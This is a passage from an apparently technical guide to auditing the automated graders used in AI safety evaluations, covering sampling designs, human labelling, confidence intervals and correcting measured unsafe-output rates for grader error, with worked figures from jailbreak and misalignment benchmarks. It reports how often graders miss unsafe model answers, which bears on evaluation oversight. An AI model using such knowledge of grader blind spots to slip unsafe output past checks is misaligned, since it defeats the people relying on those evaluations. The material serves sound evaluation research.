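| Fixed limit: short | 1% | 1% |
| Fixed limit: long | 9% | 9% |
| Own quantiles: shorter half | 1% | 7% |
| Own quantiles: longer half | 3% | 9% |

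Fixed length bands correctly show that the grader treats the two models alike at the same length. Quantile bands show a six-point difference between the models in both halves, because most outputs in the 70B model's shorter half are longer than most outputs in the 1B model's longer half.

Quantile bands guarantee enough outputs in every band. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* forms equal-sized groups this way, though by grader confidence instead of length. With fixed length limits, some cells can be nearly empty. In this example, the 70B model has 1,098 long flagged outputs but only 62 short ones, barely enough for 50 labels. If the study had collected 4,000 outputs per model instead of 10,000, there would be about 25 short ones.

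Fixed length limits are better for detecting differential error. Researchers can set them after looking at the lengths from all models together, and label every output in a cell that is too small. They should count tokens the same way for every model and save each output's exact length so that they can regroup the labels later.

### Labelling and tuning

Annotators should not see the grader's verdict or the name of the model. In *Governance by Evidence*, the reviewer saw the source text but not the automated labels or the reasons given for them. Hiding the model is harder because an answer's fluency and length can suggest the model's size. Researchers can remove model names from the text. They can also shuffle outputs from all sizes together so that any gradual change in an annotator's standards affects every model equally.

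Researchers should also not tell annotators how the sample was chosen. About a third of the outputs in the 1B audit are unsafe, compared with 5% of all the 1B model's outputs. An annotator who knows that the grader flagged half the sample may expect more harm and label borderline cases as unsafe.

Two annotators should label each output independently, and disagreements should be settled by discussion or by a third person. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, two raters who could not see the grader's decisions agreed on 52 of 60 answers and settled the other eight. The study flagged one answer because a rater may have had help from an AI system. If annotators consult a language model, their labels may share the grader's mistakes.

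Human mistakes on passed outputs distort the estimate especially badly because those outputs are heavily weighted. If annotators wrongly label two of the 99 safe passed outputs in the 1B audit as unsafe, each mistake adds 94 to the estimated number of unsafe outputs the grader missed, and the grader's apparent sensitivity falls from 81% to 59%. Checking only the labels that conflict with the grader's would bias the audit in the grader's favour, since mistakes that annotators share with the grader would remain. Labelling every output twice avoids this bias and would take about 30 hours for 1,200 outputs at 45 seconds per label, the pace in Bin Safi's guidelines.

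The audit set must also be separate from the examples researchers use to improve the grader. If they revise its instructions until it labels the audit outputs correctly, its error rates on those outputs will be lower than on new ones. Arawjo notes that evaluation tools rarely keep the two sets apart. The safest split is by prompt, so that answers to the same request do not appear in both sets.

If the grader changes later, researchers can reuse the human labels, provided they did not use them to make the change. They run the new grader on the audit set and keep the original weights, which depend on how they sampled the outputs, not on which grader they are testing.

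### An audit that reports results with and without weights

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a stratified audit to choose graders for a benchmark of emergent misalignment. They collected human labels on 425 responses covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and deliberately included many that graders find difficult.

| Kind of response | Responses available | Labelled | Responses per label |
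|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 1,924 | 31 | 62 |
| Unusual grader reply, score still readable | 20,935 | 41 | 511 |
| No readable score | 1,433 | 33 | 43 |
| Low coherence | 25,623 | 80 | 320 |
| Strong disagreement between two earlier graders | 17,403 | 80 | 218 |
| Both earlier graders scored it as aligned | 73,790 | 80 | 922 |
| Both earlier graders scored it as misaligned | 48,075 | 80 | 601 |
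| All others | 62,802 | 0 | – |

Weighting lowered agreement with human labels for all nine grader set-ups tested, even though it gives the difficult cases less influence overall. For the two graders chosen, kappa fell from 0.740 to 0.585 (Llama 3.1 70B) and from 0.624 to 0.525 (GPT-4.1 mini). One possible reason is that each response with an unusual grader reply stands for 511 others, and Llama's kappa on those responses was only 0.22, though that figure comes from about 20 responses.

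The weighted figures are also much less precise. Domingues and colleagues calculate that the roughly 185 labels behind them carry as much information as about 35 equally weighted ones. The confidence intervals were two to three times as wide as without weights and overlapped for all the candidate graders, so the team chose its graders by the unweighted figures. They also note that 60% to 65% of the total weight came from responses on which two earlier graders had agreed, where high agreement was partly built into the design. That is a fair argument for using the unweighted figures to choose between graders, but the weighted figure is the right one for describing how well a grader performs on the benchmark's responses, despite its wide interval.

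Unequal weights do not always reduce precision this much. The 200 labels in the 1B audit estimate the true rate as precisely as 470 labels from a simple random sample would. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits Kish (1965) with expressing the precision lost to unequal weights as an effective sample size. Kish's usual formula gives an effective sample size of only about 112 for this audit because it ignores how well the cells separate safe outputs from unsafe ones.

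The audit has two gaps that matter for trends. It took no labels from the "all others" group, a quarter of the available responses, so its results don't cover that group. It also did not stratify by model size, although the benchmark compares models of 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues did check whether agreement changed with model family. Outside the family that supplied most of the labelled responses, kappa fell by 0.10 and 0.04 for the chosen graders, and by 0.29 and 0.28 for two others. These drops could mean that the graders' error rates differ between families, but kappa would also fall if misalignment were rarer in the other families.

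### Estimating grader and model effects together

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a way to check a grader and compare models in the same analysis. It uses a generalised linear model, a form of regression that adds up the effects of several factors and converts the total into a prediction. According to the institute, this model can handle yes-or-no labels, ratings and counts. The paper's version is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

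In their main example, Dubois and colleagues have a human and an automated grader score the same 100 answers, half from one model and half from another. One term in the regression measures whether the automated grader is stricter than the human, and another measures whether one model scores higher. They then add a term for each combination of grader and model, which shows whether a grader favours a particular model. They use these terms to look for graders that favour their own model family, but the same terms can also show whether a grader favours models of a particular size.

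For an audit set with a human label and a grader label on every output, the regression could be:

log-odds of an "unsafe" label = baseline + labeller + model + labeller × model + length + labeller × length

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Labeller | Whether the grader flags more outputs than humans do |
| Model | Whether the models' outputs differ in how often they are unsafe |
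| Labeller × model | Whether the gap between grader and humans changes with the model |
| Length | Whether longer outputs are more often unsafe |
| Labeller × length | Whether the grader reacts to length more than humans do |

In the running example, humans flag 5% of outputs from both models, while the grader flags 5.9% from the 1B model and 11.6% from the 70B model. On the log-odds scale, the grader's rate is higher than the humans' by 0.17 for the 1B model and 0.91 for the 70B model. Without the length terms, the labeler × model term would be the difference between these two gaps, 0.74. If adding the length terms brings it close to zero, length probably explains why the gap differs between the models.

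A labeller × model term can also appear when the grader's error rates are the same for both models. Suppose the true rate is 1% for the first model and 10% for the second, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% on both. The measured rates are then 2.8% and 9.8%, and the gap between grader and humans changes by −1.06 on the log-odds scale from the first model to the second.

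A small change to the regression solves this problem. Instead of treating the human as another labeller, researchers can use the human label to predict the grader's:

log-odds that the grader flags = baseline + human label + model + human label × model + length + human label × length

If we again ignore the length terms, the model effect among safe outputs now measures the change in the false-positive rate. In the running example, that rate rises from 2% to 8%, which gives a model effect of 1.45. Among unsafe outputs, the model effect measures the change in sensitivity, which is zero.

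The regression also has to account for how researchers drew the audit set. If they took 100 flagged and 100 passed outputs from each model and ignored the sampling weights, the estimated effect among safe outputs would be 0.71 instead of 1.45.

*Skewed Score* uses only simulated data, so it demonstrates the method but provides no evidence about real graders. The method also can't compensate for having too few unsafe outputs that the grader missed. Dubois and colleagues start from the assumption that most effects lie within about one unit of zero on the log-odds scale. With only one or two missed outputs per model, the estimated change in sensitivity would mostly reflect that assumption.

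They suggest treating an effect as negligible if its whole plausible range lies within about 0.18 of zero. For a rare behaviour, researchers should convert that threshold to percentage points. An effect of 0.18 would raise a false-positive rate from 2.0% to 2.4%. That 0.4-point increase is small compared with a five-point trend, but larger than a rise in the true rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

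## Estimating false positives and false negatives for each model

Once researchers have human labels for each model's answers, they can count the grader's mistakes on each model. The research organisation FAR.AI published such a count in *AI Security Leaderboard*, which tests how well leading models resist harmful requests. Its grader used GPT-5.4-mini to give each answer three scores from 0 to 1, for compliance, relevance to the request, and the share of the expected harmful details it contained. The grader flagged an answer only if the first two scores each reached 0.75 and the third reached 0.5. Requiring all three keeps false positives rare, but the grader misses more unsafe answers.

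Five members of FAR.AI's red team, the staff who look for weaknesses in models, labelled 600 answers from four models. They first practised on ten shared examples and refined their instructions. A second person independently labelled 20% of the answers, and agreement was good (kappa 0.80). Reviewers then relabelled the 84 answers on which the grader and the first human label disagreed to produce these final figures.

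| Model | False positives | False-positive rate (95% interval) | False negatives | False-negative rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | 0.0% (0.0–3.7%) | 0 of 0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | 2.0% (0.6–7.0%) | 0 of 0 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 | 4.6% (1.8–11.2%) | 21 of 85 | 24.7% (16.8–34.8%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 | 3.0% (0.8–10.2%) | 37 of 161 | 23.0% (17.2–30.1%) |

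The labellers were not specialists in subjects such as chemistry or biology and did not check whether the instructions in an answer would work, so the false-positive rates probably leave out many answers with convincing instructions that would fail.

The rates for Gemini and Grok are also unweighted. FAR.AI drew the Opus and GPT answers at random, but chose the 400 Gemini and Grok answers so that the grader had flagged about half of them. In the Gemini sample, 64 of the 68 flagged answers and 21 of the 104 passed answers were unsafe, which gives a false-negative rate of 25% and a false-positive rate of 4.6%. If the grader flags 10% of all Gemini's answers, and the same shares of flagged and passed answers are unsafe, those rates become about 66% and 0.8%. The published rates describe the grader's performance on the audit sample, which may differ a lot from its performance on all of these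 two models' answers.

### Wilson intervals and zero counts

The table gives Wilson intervals, which contain every true error rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. If the grader makes x errors on n outputs and p = x / n, the 95% interval contains every rate r for which:

|p − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

The right-hand side is the usual margin for chance variation when the true rate is r. A simpler textbook interval uses the observed rate p there instead of r. That fails when the count is zero, because 0 errors in 100 outputs would give a margin of zero, as if the grader could never make a mistake. With the Wilson method, a count of zero gives:

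upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

The 3.84 is 1.96 squared. For Opus, the upper limit is 3.84 / 103.84 = 3.7%. A quicker approximation, the rule of three, gives 3 / n, or 3% here. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 outputs would be only about 5%. The Wilson limit is higher mainly because it belongs to a two-sided interval, which leaves a smaller chance of error on each side.

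These intervals are wide compared with the rate of a rare behaviour. The grader's false-positive rate on GPT-5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 7.0%. For a model with a true rate of 5%, the measured rate would differ by about six percentage points between the two ends of that range. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would take about 380 safe outputs with no false positives.

Researchers can estimate the likely width of a confidence interval before they label anything. *Multicenter evaluation of the Idylla IDH1-2 Mutation Assay Kit*, a study of a brain-tumour test, simulated Wilson intervals for 50 to 300 samples, assuming 95% sensitivity and that half the samples were positive. Under those assumptions, the interval for sensitivity is about 20 percentage points wide with 50 samples and 7 points wide with 300. If only 5% of the 300 samples were positive, it would be about 27 points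 wide, because only the 15 positive samples would count towards sensitivity.

### Models with no unsafe outputs

Researchers cannot estimate a false-negative rate for a model that produced no unsafe outputs, and the estimate is fragile when there are only a few. For GPT-5.5, the first human labellers marked five answers as unsafe. The grader had passed all five, giving a false-negative rate of 100% (56.6–100%). When reviewers relabelled these answers without seeing the earlier labels, they judged all five safe, which left no unsafe answers from which to estimate the rate.

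Human labelers mislabeled 5 of 100 safe answers, which is a modest error rate. Those errors would have had little effect on a model with many unsafe answers, but here they accounted for every apparent miss. Reviewers also overturned 8 of the grader's 29 apparent misses on Gemini and 3 of its 40 on Grok. Human mistakes therefore made up a larger share of apparent misses for models with fewer unsafe answers in the sample.

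An empty cell means that the grader's miss rate is unknown, but the resulting error in the measured unsafe rate may still be small in percentage points. Humans found no unsafe answers in a random sample of 100 from GPT-5.5, so its true unsafe rate on such requests is probably below 3.7%. Even a grader that missed every unsafe answer would then understate the rate by less than 3.7 percentage points. An error of that size could still hide a trend in a rare behaviour. If the true rate rose from 0.3% to 3% with model size and the grader caught almost none of the unsafe outputs, the measured rate would stay flat.

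### Overlapping intervals and equal error

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI acknowledges that its grader misses many unsafe answers, but argues that this does not affect relative comparisons because the error rates are similar across models. The false-negative rates for Gemini and Grok are 24.7% and 23.0%, and their intervals overlap almost completely. However, the 95% interval for the 1.7-point difference runs from about −9 to +13 points, so the data are consistent with either equal rates or a substantial gap. Narrowing this interval to ±5 points would take about 560 unsafe outputs from each model.

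Two models' error rates can also differ even when their intervals overlap. The false-positive intervals for Gemini and Opus overlap between 1.8% and 3.7%, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.045, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two rates were equal. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because Gemini and Opus differ the most of the six possible pairs and because the sample contained extra flagged answers from Gemini, which inflates its rate.

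The leaderboard's main measure amplifies small differences in grader sensitivity. FAR.AI counts how many prompting methods get unsafe answers to at least 75% of the 72 requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Suppose a method gets unsafe answers to all 72. If the grader catches 83% of unsafe answers and its errors are independent, the method has about a 97% chance of being counted. If the grader catches 65%, the chance is about 5%. Both sensitivities lie within the interval for Gemini.

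The grader also missed a larger share of unsafe answers in biology (33%) than in cybersecurity (11%). At a 33% miss rate, a method that worked on every request would have only about an 8% chance of reaching the bar. In FAR.AI's random search, no method reached the bar in biology for any of the four ranked models. Grader error may not be the reason, since the developers' filters blocked most plainly worded biology requests before the models could answer. But because the grader missed so many unsafe answers, this result is weak evidence that the models are safe in biology.

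FAR.AI's argument is more convincing for large gaps. The random search found 63 working methods for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Humans found no unsafe answers among the 200 from earlier Claude and GPT models, which suggests that grader error did not create the gap between the Claude and GPT models and the other two. The audit does not establish that Grok is 3.5 times as vulnerable as Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only ranked model whose answers it included, and its Grok answers came from an older version.

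### Relabelling only the disagreements

The second round of labelling lowered the overall false-negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6% and the false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3%. Reviewers saw only the answers on which the grader and the human label disagreed, so the review could not have raised either rate. Each time they overturned a human label, an apparent grader error became a correct verdict, but any mistakes that the grader and the human label shared among the other 516 answers remained. If 10 of the 330 answers that both had marked safe were unsafe, the false-negative rate would be 26.6%.

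Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis. As Green, Black and Johnson (1998) explain in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, a new test for an infection may be more sensitive than the reference test, and the extra infections it finds then look like false positives. Laboratories therefore ran further tests on those specimens and reclassified patients as infected if the results supported the new test.

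A grader that carries no information shows how large the bias can be. Suppose humans correctly label 100 of 1,000 outputs as unsafe, and the grader flags 100 at random. On average, they agree on 10 unsafe and 810 safe outputs and disagree on 180. The grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate are both 10%, so its J is zero. If a reviewer then settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, about half of the decisions match the grader's label. Its measured sensitivity rises to 55%, its false-positive rate falls to 5%, and its J rises to 0.50. FAR.AI's reviewers upheld 66 of the 84 original labels, so any bias in that audit is probably much smaller.

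McAdam (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis*, also used a hypothetical example to show how much the procedure can inflate a test's apparent performance. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, agreed. Defenders argued that the procedure causes little bias in specificity, but Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputed this.

The FAR.AI audit also fits the definition of differential verification bias in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation*, a review of studies on how well police officers recognise drug use. This bias arises when researchers use two reference tests of unequal accuracy and the result of the test under study determines which reference test each case receives. In FAR.AI's audit, the final label came from a second review only if the grader had disagreed with the first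 label.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends a better design, in which researchers apply the reference standard to every disagreement and to a random sample of the agreements, then adjust the estimates for the sampling. FAR.AI's reviewers could have relabelled the 84 disagreements and a random 100 of the 516 agreements. If they had overturned two of the 100, they could have estimated that the grader and the first label were both wrong on about 10 of the 516. FAR.AI already had some of the necessary data, but used it only to calculate kappa. It had second labels for 120 answers, and if it chose those answers at random, the grader and the first label agreed on about 100 of them.

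Some medical studies publish their review of disagreements but leave the main results unchanged. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports a third test on 86 disagreements, which supported the new test in 55 of them. The study reclassified none of them, because it had used the third test only on disagreements and that test could also be wrong. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also reports follow-up tests without recalculating performance.

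The tie-breaker should also fail for different reasons from the tests whose disagreements it settles. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods* reviewed ten studies, four of which had checked their disagreements, and found that the confirmatory tests were not independent enough. In a safety study, a second language model could be a poor tie-breaker because it could be too similar to the first.

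### Two graders and five models in MultiBreak

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of harmful requests spread over several turns of conversation and compares two graders with human labels on answers from five models. It reports agreement, kappa and false-positive rates, but not false-negative rates or label counts. All its figures are consistent with 149 labels per model, so the missing numbers can be inferred. Everything in the table except agreement, kappa and the false-positive percentages is inferred this way.

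| Model | Grader | Agreement | Kappa | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | Llama Guard | 77.2% | 0.145 | 60.0% (9 of 15) | 19% (25 of 134) |
| DeepSeek-7B | GPT | 13.4% | 0.008 | 0.0% (0 of 15) | 96% (129 of 134) |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama Guard | 79.2% | 0.124 | 55.6% (5 of 9) | 19% (26 of 140) |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT | 14.1% | −0.002 | 11.1% (1 of 9) | 91% (127 of 140) |
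| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0.526 | 17.8% (8 of 45) | 24% (25 of 104) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | GPT | 88.6% | 0.738 | 13.3% (6 of 45) | 11% (11 of 104) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Llama Guard | 79.2% | 0.338 | 0.0% (0 of 11) | 22% (31 of 138) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT | 91.3% | 0.536 | 18.2% (2 of 11) | 8% (11 of 138) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard | 92.6% | 0.827 | 2.4% (1 of 41) | 9% (10 of 108) |
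| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT | 45.6% | 0.147 | 2.4% (1 of 41) | 74% (80 of 108) |

Most of these answers were unsafe, so the false-positive rates are less certain than the false-negative rates. Llama Guard's 0% false-positive rate on GPT-4.1-mini is based on only 11 safe answers, and its Wilson interval extends to 26%.

The GPT-based grader missed nearly all of DeepSeek-7B's unsafe answers. It flagged 3% of the model's answers, while humans judged 90% unsafe. For GPT-4.1-mini, it flagged 87% and humans judged 93% unsafe. Two models with nearly the same true rate would therefore appear very different. Judged by false-positive rates alone, the grader would look best on DeepSeek, where it wrongly flagged nothing. Model size doesn't explain all of the variation in its errors, because its false-negative rate ranged from 74% to 96% across DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, which all have 7 to 8 billion parameters.

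However, the audit sample does not match the full benchmark. The GPT-based grader flagged 3% of DeepSeek's answers in the sample but 27% in the benchmark, and 19% of Llama's answers in the sample but 63% in the benchmark. For the Gemini and GPT models, the two rates were within about six points of each other. Song and colleagues report using GPT-4o-mini as the grader for their main results and GPT-4.1-mini for the human evaluation. A different grader or an unrepresentative sample could explain the mismatch, and either would make it unsafe to apply the audit's error rates to the benchmark's published results.

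### Partial pooling

FAR.AI's audit has too few unsafe outputs from some models, and MultiBreak's has too few safe ones. A hierarchical model can help by estimating the error rates of all the models together and pulling the noisiest ones towards a common mean, which statisticians call partial pooling. A simple version is:

estimate = (errors observed + k × common rate) / (outputs checked + k)

The number k works like a set of extra outputs with the common error rate. The fewer labels a model has, the further its estimate moves towards that rate. Researchers normally let the hierarchical model estimate k, which is large when the models' rates differ by little more than chance would produce. With k at 200 and FAR.AI's overall false-positive rate of 2.3%, the estimate for Opus would rise from 0% to 1.5%, and the estimate for Gemini would fall from 4.6% to 3.0%.

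Partial pooling keeps one or two chance errors from dominating an estimate, but it adds no information about the false-negative rate of a model with no unsafe outputs. The formula gives such a model the common rate. Opus and GPT-5.5 would both receive a false-negative rate of about 24%, which comes entirely from Gemini and Grok.

Researchers can test how much such an assumption matters. *Variation in Specificity of HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests over Place and Time* used a Bayesian model to estimate the error rates of HIV tests from their disagreements. The estimated sensitivity of one test was low in Congo-Brazzaville, but that estimate came from only 10 to 50 tests a month. When the researchers refitted the model assuming that no test missed an infection, their estimates of prevalence and specificity changed only slightly. A safety study could likewise compare its results under a low and a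 high sensitivity for each empty cell.

The main objection to pooling in a size study is that it can remove the difference the audit is meant to detect. Suppose the grader's false-positive rate rises with model size, as in the running example, and the audit includes 50 safe outputs from each of four models.

| Model | False positives | Rate from the model's own labels | Rate after pooling (k = 150) |
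|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1 of 50 | 2% | 4.3% |
| 4B | 2 of 50 | 4% | 4.8% |
| 17B | 3 of 50 | 6% | 5.3% |
| 70B | 4 of 50 | 8% | 5.8% |

Differences this large would often arise by chance in such small samples, so fitting a hierarchical model would give a large k. Pooling shrinks the estimated gap in false positive rate between the smallest and largest models from six points to 1.5. If every model's true rate of unsafe behaviour is 5%, the measured rate rises by 5.7 points, but the pooled error rates account for only 1.4 of them. The other 4.3 points would look like a real increase.

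Researchers can avoid this by including size in the model:

log-odds of a false positive = baseline + slope × log(model size) + the model's own deviation

This pulls each estimate towards a line instead of a single mean. In the example, the line runs from about 2% for the 1B model to about 8% for the 70B model, so pooling no longer hides the trend. The slope is still very uncertain because it depends on only ten false positives, and a strong starting assumption that it is near zero will flatten the line again. A smooth line can also hide a single model on which the grader does unusually badly, so the unpooled counts are still worth checking.

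### Planted unsafe outputs

Researchers can also fill an empty cell by planting known unsafe outputs and counting how many the grader flags. Medical laboratories do something similar with spiked specimens. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a review of tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea, describes a study that tested specimens with and without added chlamydia, partly to find out how often something in a specimen interferes with detection.

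A grader that flags 95 of 100 planted unsafe outputs has an estimated sensitivity of 95%, with a Wilson interval of 88.8% to 97.8%. That interval reflects only sampling error for outputs like the planted ones, which may be easier to detect than natural ones. People writing unsafe examples tend to make them clear, while the outputs that graders miss are often hedged or only partly compliant. If the grader catches 95% of planted outputs but 60% of natural ones, researchers will expect it to miss 5% of natural unsafe outputs when it misses 40%.

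If researchers use the same planted outputs for every model, the grader will give them the same labels each time, apart from random variation. Its sensitivity will then look equal across models even if it differs on their natural outputs. Detecting a difference requires planted outputs that resemble each model's own writing. Researchers could take a model's safe answers and add unsafe content while keeping the style and approximate length. Keeping the style matters because style alone can change a grader's errors, as Eiras and colleagues found in their rewriting tests.

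Researchers can check planted unsafe outputs against natural ones for models that produce plenty of the latter. In FAR.AI's audit, Grok supplied 161 natural unsafe outputs, and the grader caught 77% of them. If the grader caught 95% of planted outputs in Grok's style, testing on planted outputs would overstate its sensitivity to Grok's natural ones by 18 percentage points. Researchers could not measure that gap for Opus, which supplied no natural unsafe outputs.

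## Correcting a measured rate for known grader error

When researchers know a grader's error rates on a model, they can work back from the measured rate to the true one. The measured rate equals the false-positive rate plus J times the true rate, and solving that equation for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Machine-learning researchers call it adjusted count. In the running example, it recovers both models' true rates.

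| | 1B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 5.9% | 11.6% |
| Measured rate minus false-positive rate | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| J | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Corrected rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The false trend disappears because each model's rate is corrected using the grader's error rates for that model. Using the 1B model's error rates for both would give the 70B model a corrected rate of 12.3%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) likewise applies the formula separately to each group of patients being compared, unless the error rates can be assumed to be equal.

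### How precise a corrected rate is

An audit only estimates the error rates, and its chance errors carry over into the corrected rate. The approximate variance is:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of graded outputs, and θ is the corrected rate. The audit estimates the specificity, q₀, from m₀ safe outputs and the sensitivity, q₁, from m₁ unsafe ones. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

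Each term in the brackets is the sampling variance of one estimate, multiplied by the square of that estimate's effect on the result. If an audit overstates the false-positive rate by one point, the corrected rate falls by (1 − θ)/J points, or 1.3 points for the 70B model. Overstating the sensitivity by one point lowers the corrected rate by only θ/J points, or 0.07 points. The formula assumes that the audited outputs are random samples of the model's safe and unsafe outputs, separate from the graded ones.

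Suppose researchers grade 10,000 outputs from each model and audit 200 safe and 50 unsafe ones.

| | 1B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the corrected rate | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Share of variance from the graded outputs | 5% | 3% |
| Share from the 200 safe audited outputs | 87% | 95% |
| Share from the 50 unsafe audited outputs | 8% | 2% |

Grading a million outputs per model instead of 10,000 would barely reduce the standard errors, from 1.29 to 1.26 points for the small model and from 2.60 to 2.56 for the large one.

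The standard error of the change between the models is √(1.3² + 2.6²), or 2.9 points. The study would therefore typically report no change, with a 95% margin of 5.7 points either way, which is as large as the false trend the correction was meant to remove. If the true rate doubled from 5% to 10%, a significance test at the usual 5% level would miss the rise about six times in ten. A rise would have to be about 8 points to have an 80% chance of detection. With 2,000 safe audited outputs per model, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points, and a rise of 3.3 points would have the same chance of detection.

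### Confidence intervals and the split of human labels

The simplest 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but like the textbook interval for a single error rate, it is unreliable when an audit finds few or no errors. Lee and colleagues instead use Lang and Reiczigel's 2014 interval. It adds one correct and one incorrect grader label to both the safe and the unsafe part of the audit, adds about two flagged and two passed outputs to the graded set, and shifts the centre slightly. In the running example, this interval is 1.7% to 7.4% for the 1B model and 0% to 9.7% for the 70B model.

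Lee and colleagues tested this interval in simulations of a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. They tried 21 true rates from 0% to 100% and ran 10,000 simulations at each. Each simulation used 1,000 graded outputs and 200 human labels. The corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the grader's false positives and false negatives roughly cancelled out.

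Flor, Weiß and colleagues reached a similar result in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (2020), using about a million simulated data sets that covered many error rates and sample sizes. The Lang–Reiczigel interval again contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while four older intervals contained it much less often. Three of those are too narrow because they treat the estimated error rates as exact.

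The interval also performed well on real data. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often each of six chatbots won head-to-head comparisons in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With human labels on 10% of the comparisons, the intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time. However, they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would make them of little use for a behaviour with a true rate of 5%.

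The split of human labels affects the width. For the narrowest interval, Lee and colleagues derive this approximate rule:

safe labels / unsafe labels = (1/p − 1) × √(false-positive rate / false-negative rate)

The rule requires rough error rates, which come from a pilot with about ten safe and ten unsafe outputs. In the running example, it gives a ratio of about five safe outputs to one unsafe output at both sizes, close to the 200 and 50 above. But it uses the measured rate in place of the true rate, so it calls for too few safe outputs when false positives inflate the measured rate. Minimising the variance directly gives a ratio of about 13 to 1 for the 70B model, but this lowers the standard error only from 2.6 to 2.5 points.

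If 5% of outputs are truly unsafe, finding 50 of them would take about 1,000 human labels on randomly sampled outputs. Sampling by grader verdict takes fewer labels, but estimating the error rates then requires sampling weights and a different variance formula.

The correction also works for graders with more than two labels, such as refusal, safe help and unsafe help. It then uses a table of error rates for every pair of true and assigned labels in place of sensitivity and specificity, and inverts that table as a matrix instead of dividing by J. In a six-category simulation by Lee and colleagues, the grader placed 312 of 1,000 items in a category that truly held 250, and the correction reduced the count to 265. The 200 human labels had to cover all six categories, so the corrected count was about five times as variable as the uncorrected one.

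### When human labels alone are more precise

If researchers have human labels on a random sample of a model's outputs, they can estimate the true rate from those labels and ignore the grader. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting the grader's rate is more precise than this for the same number of labels. With unlimited graded outputs and a large audit, correction is better if:

θ(1 − θ) > [(1 − θ) · q₀(1 − q₀) + θ · q₁(1 − q₁)] / J²

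In the running example, the two sides are nearly equal for the 1B model (0.048 and 0.044). For the 70B model they are 0.048 and 0.150, so the correction would need about three times as many human labels to match the precision of the labels alone. When a behaviour is rare, the grader must be very good for correction to be more precise than human labels alone. Even with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, correction is less precise if the true rate is below 6.3%.

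Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, and none met this condition at any true rate, though GPT-4.1-mini could meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction-powered inference, another way to combine the two kinds of label, has a smaller variance in large samples.

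When a model's own outputs have had a weighted audit, the correction only reproduces the audit's estimate of the true rate. In the audit of 100 flagged and 100 passed outputs from the 1B model, the weighted human labels gave an estimated true rate of 4.95%. Putting that audit's sensitivity and false-positive rate into the formula gives 4.95% again, because all three figures come from the same weighted counts.

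The correction is more useful when the labelled outputs have a different unsafe share from the model's outputs as a whole. An audit of 200 safe and 50 unsafe outputs is 20% unsafe by design, so its unsafe share does not estimate the model's true rate, but it can still be used to estimate the grader's error rates. In simulations, Lee and colleagues held the true rate at 50% and varied the share of positives in the labelled set from 25% to 75%, and the corrected rate remained unbiased. This requires the grader's error rate on safe outputs to be the same in the audit as in the model's outputs as a whole, and likewise for unsafe outputs. An audit with unusually clear unsafe examples would violate that requirement.

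### When correction increases the error

The correction removes the grader's bias but adds chance error from the audit. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, includes both, so the correction can raise it. The table shows the square root of this error for the running example, with the 200 safe and 50 unsafe labels per model.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
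|---|---|---|
| 1B rate | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 70B rate | 6.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Change between the models | 5.7 points | 2.9 points |

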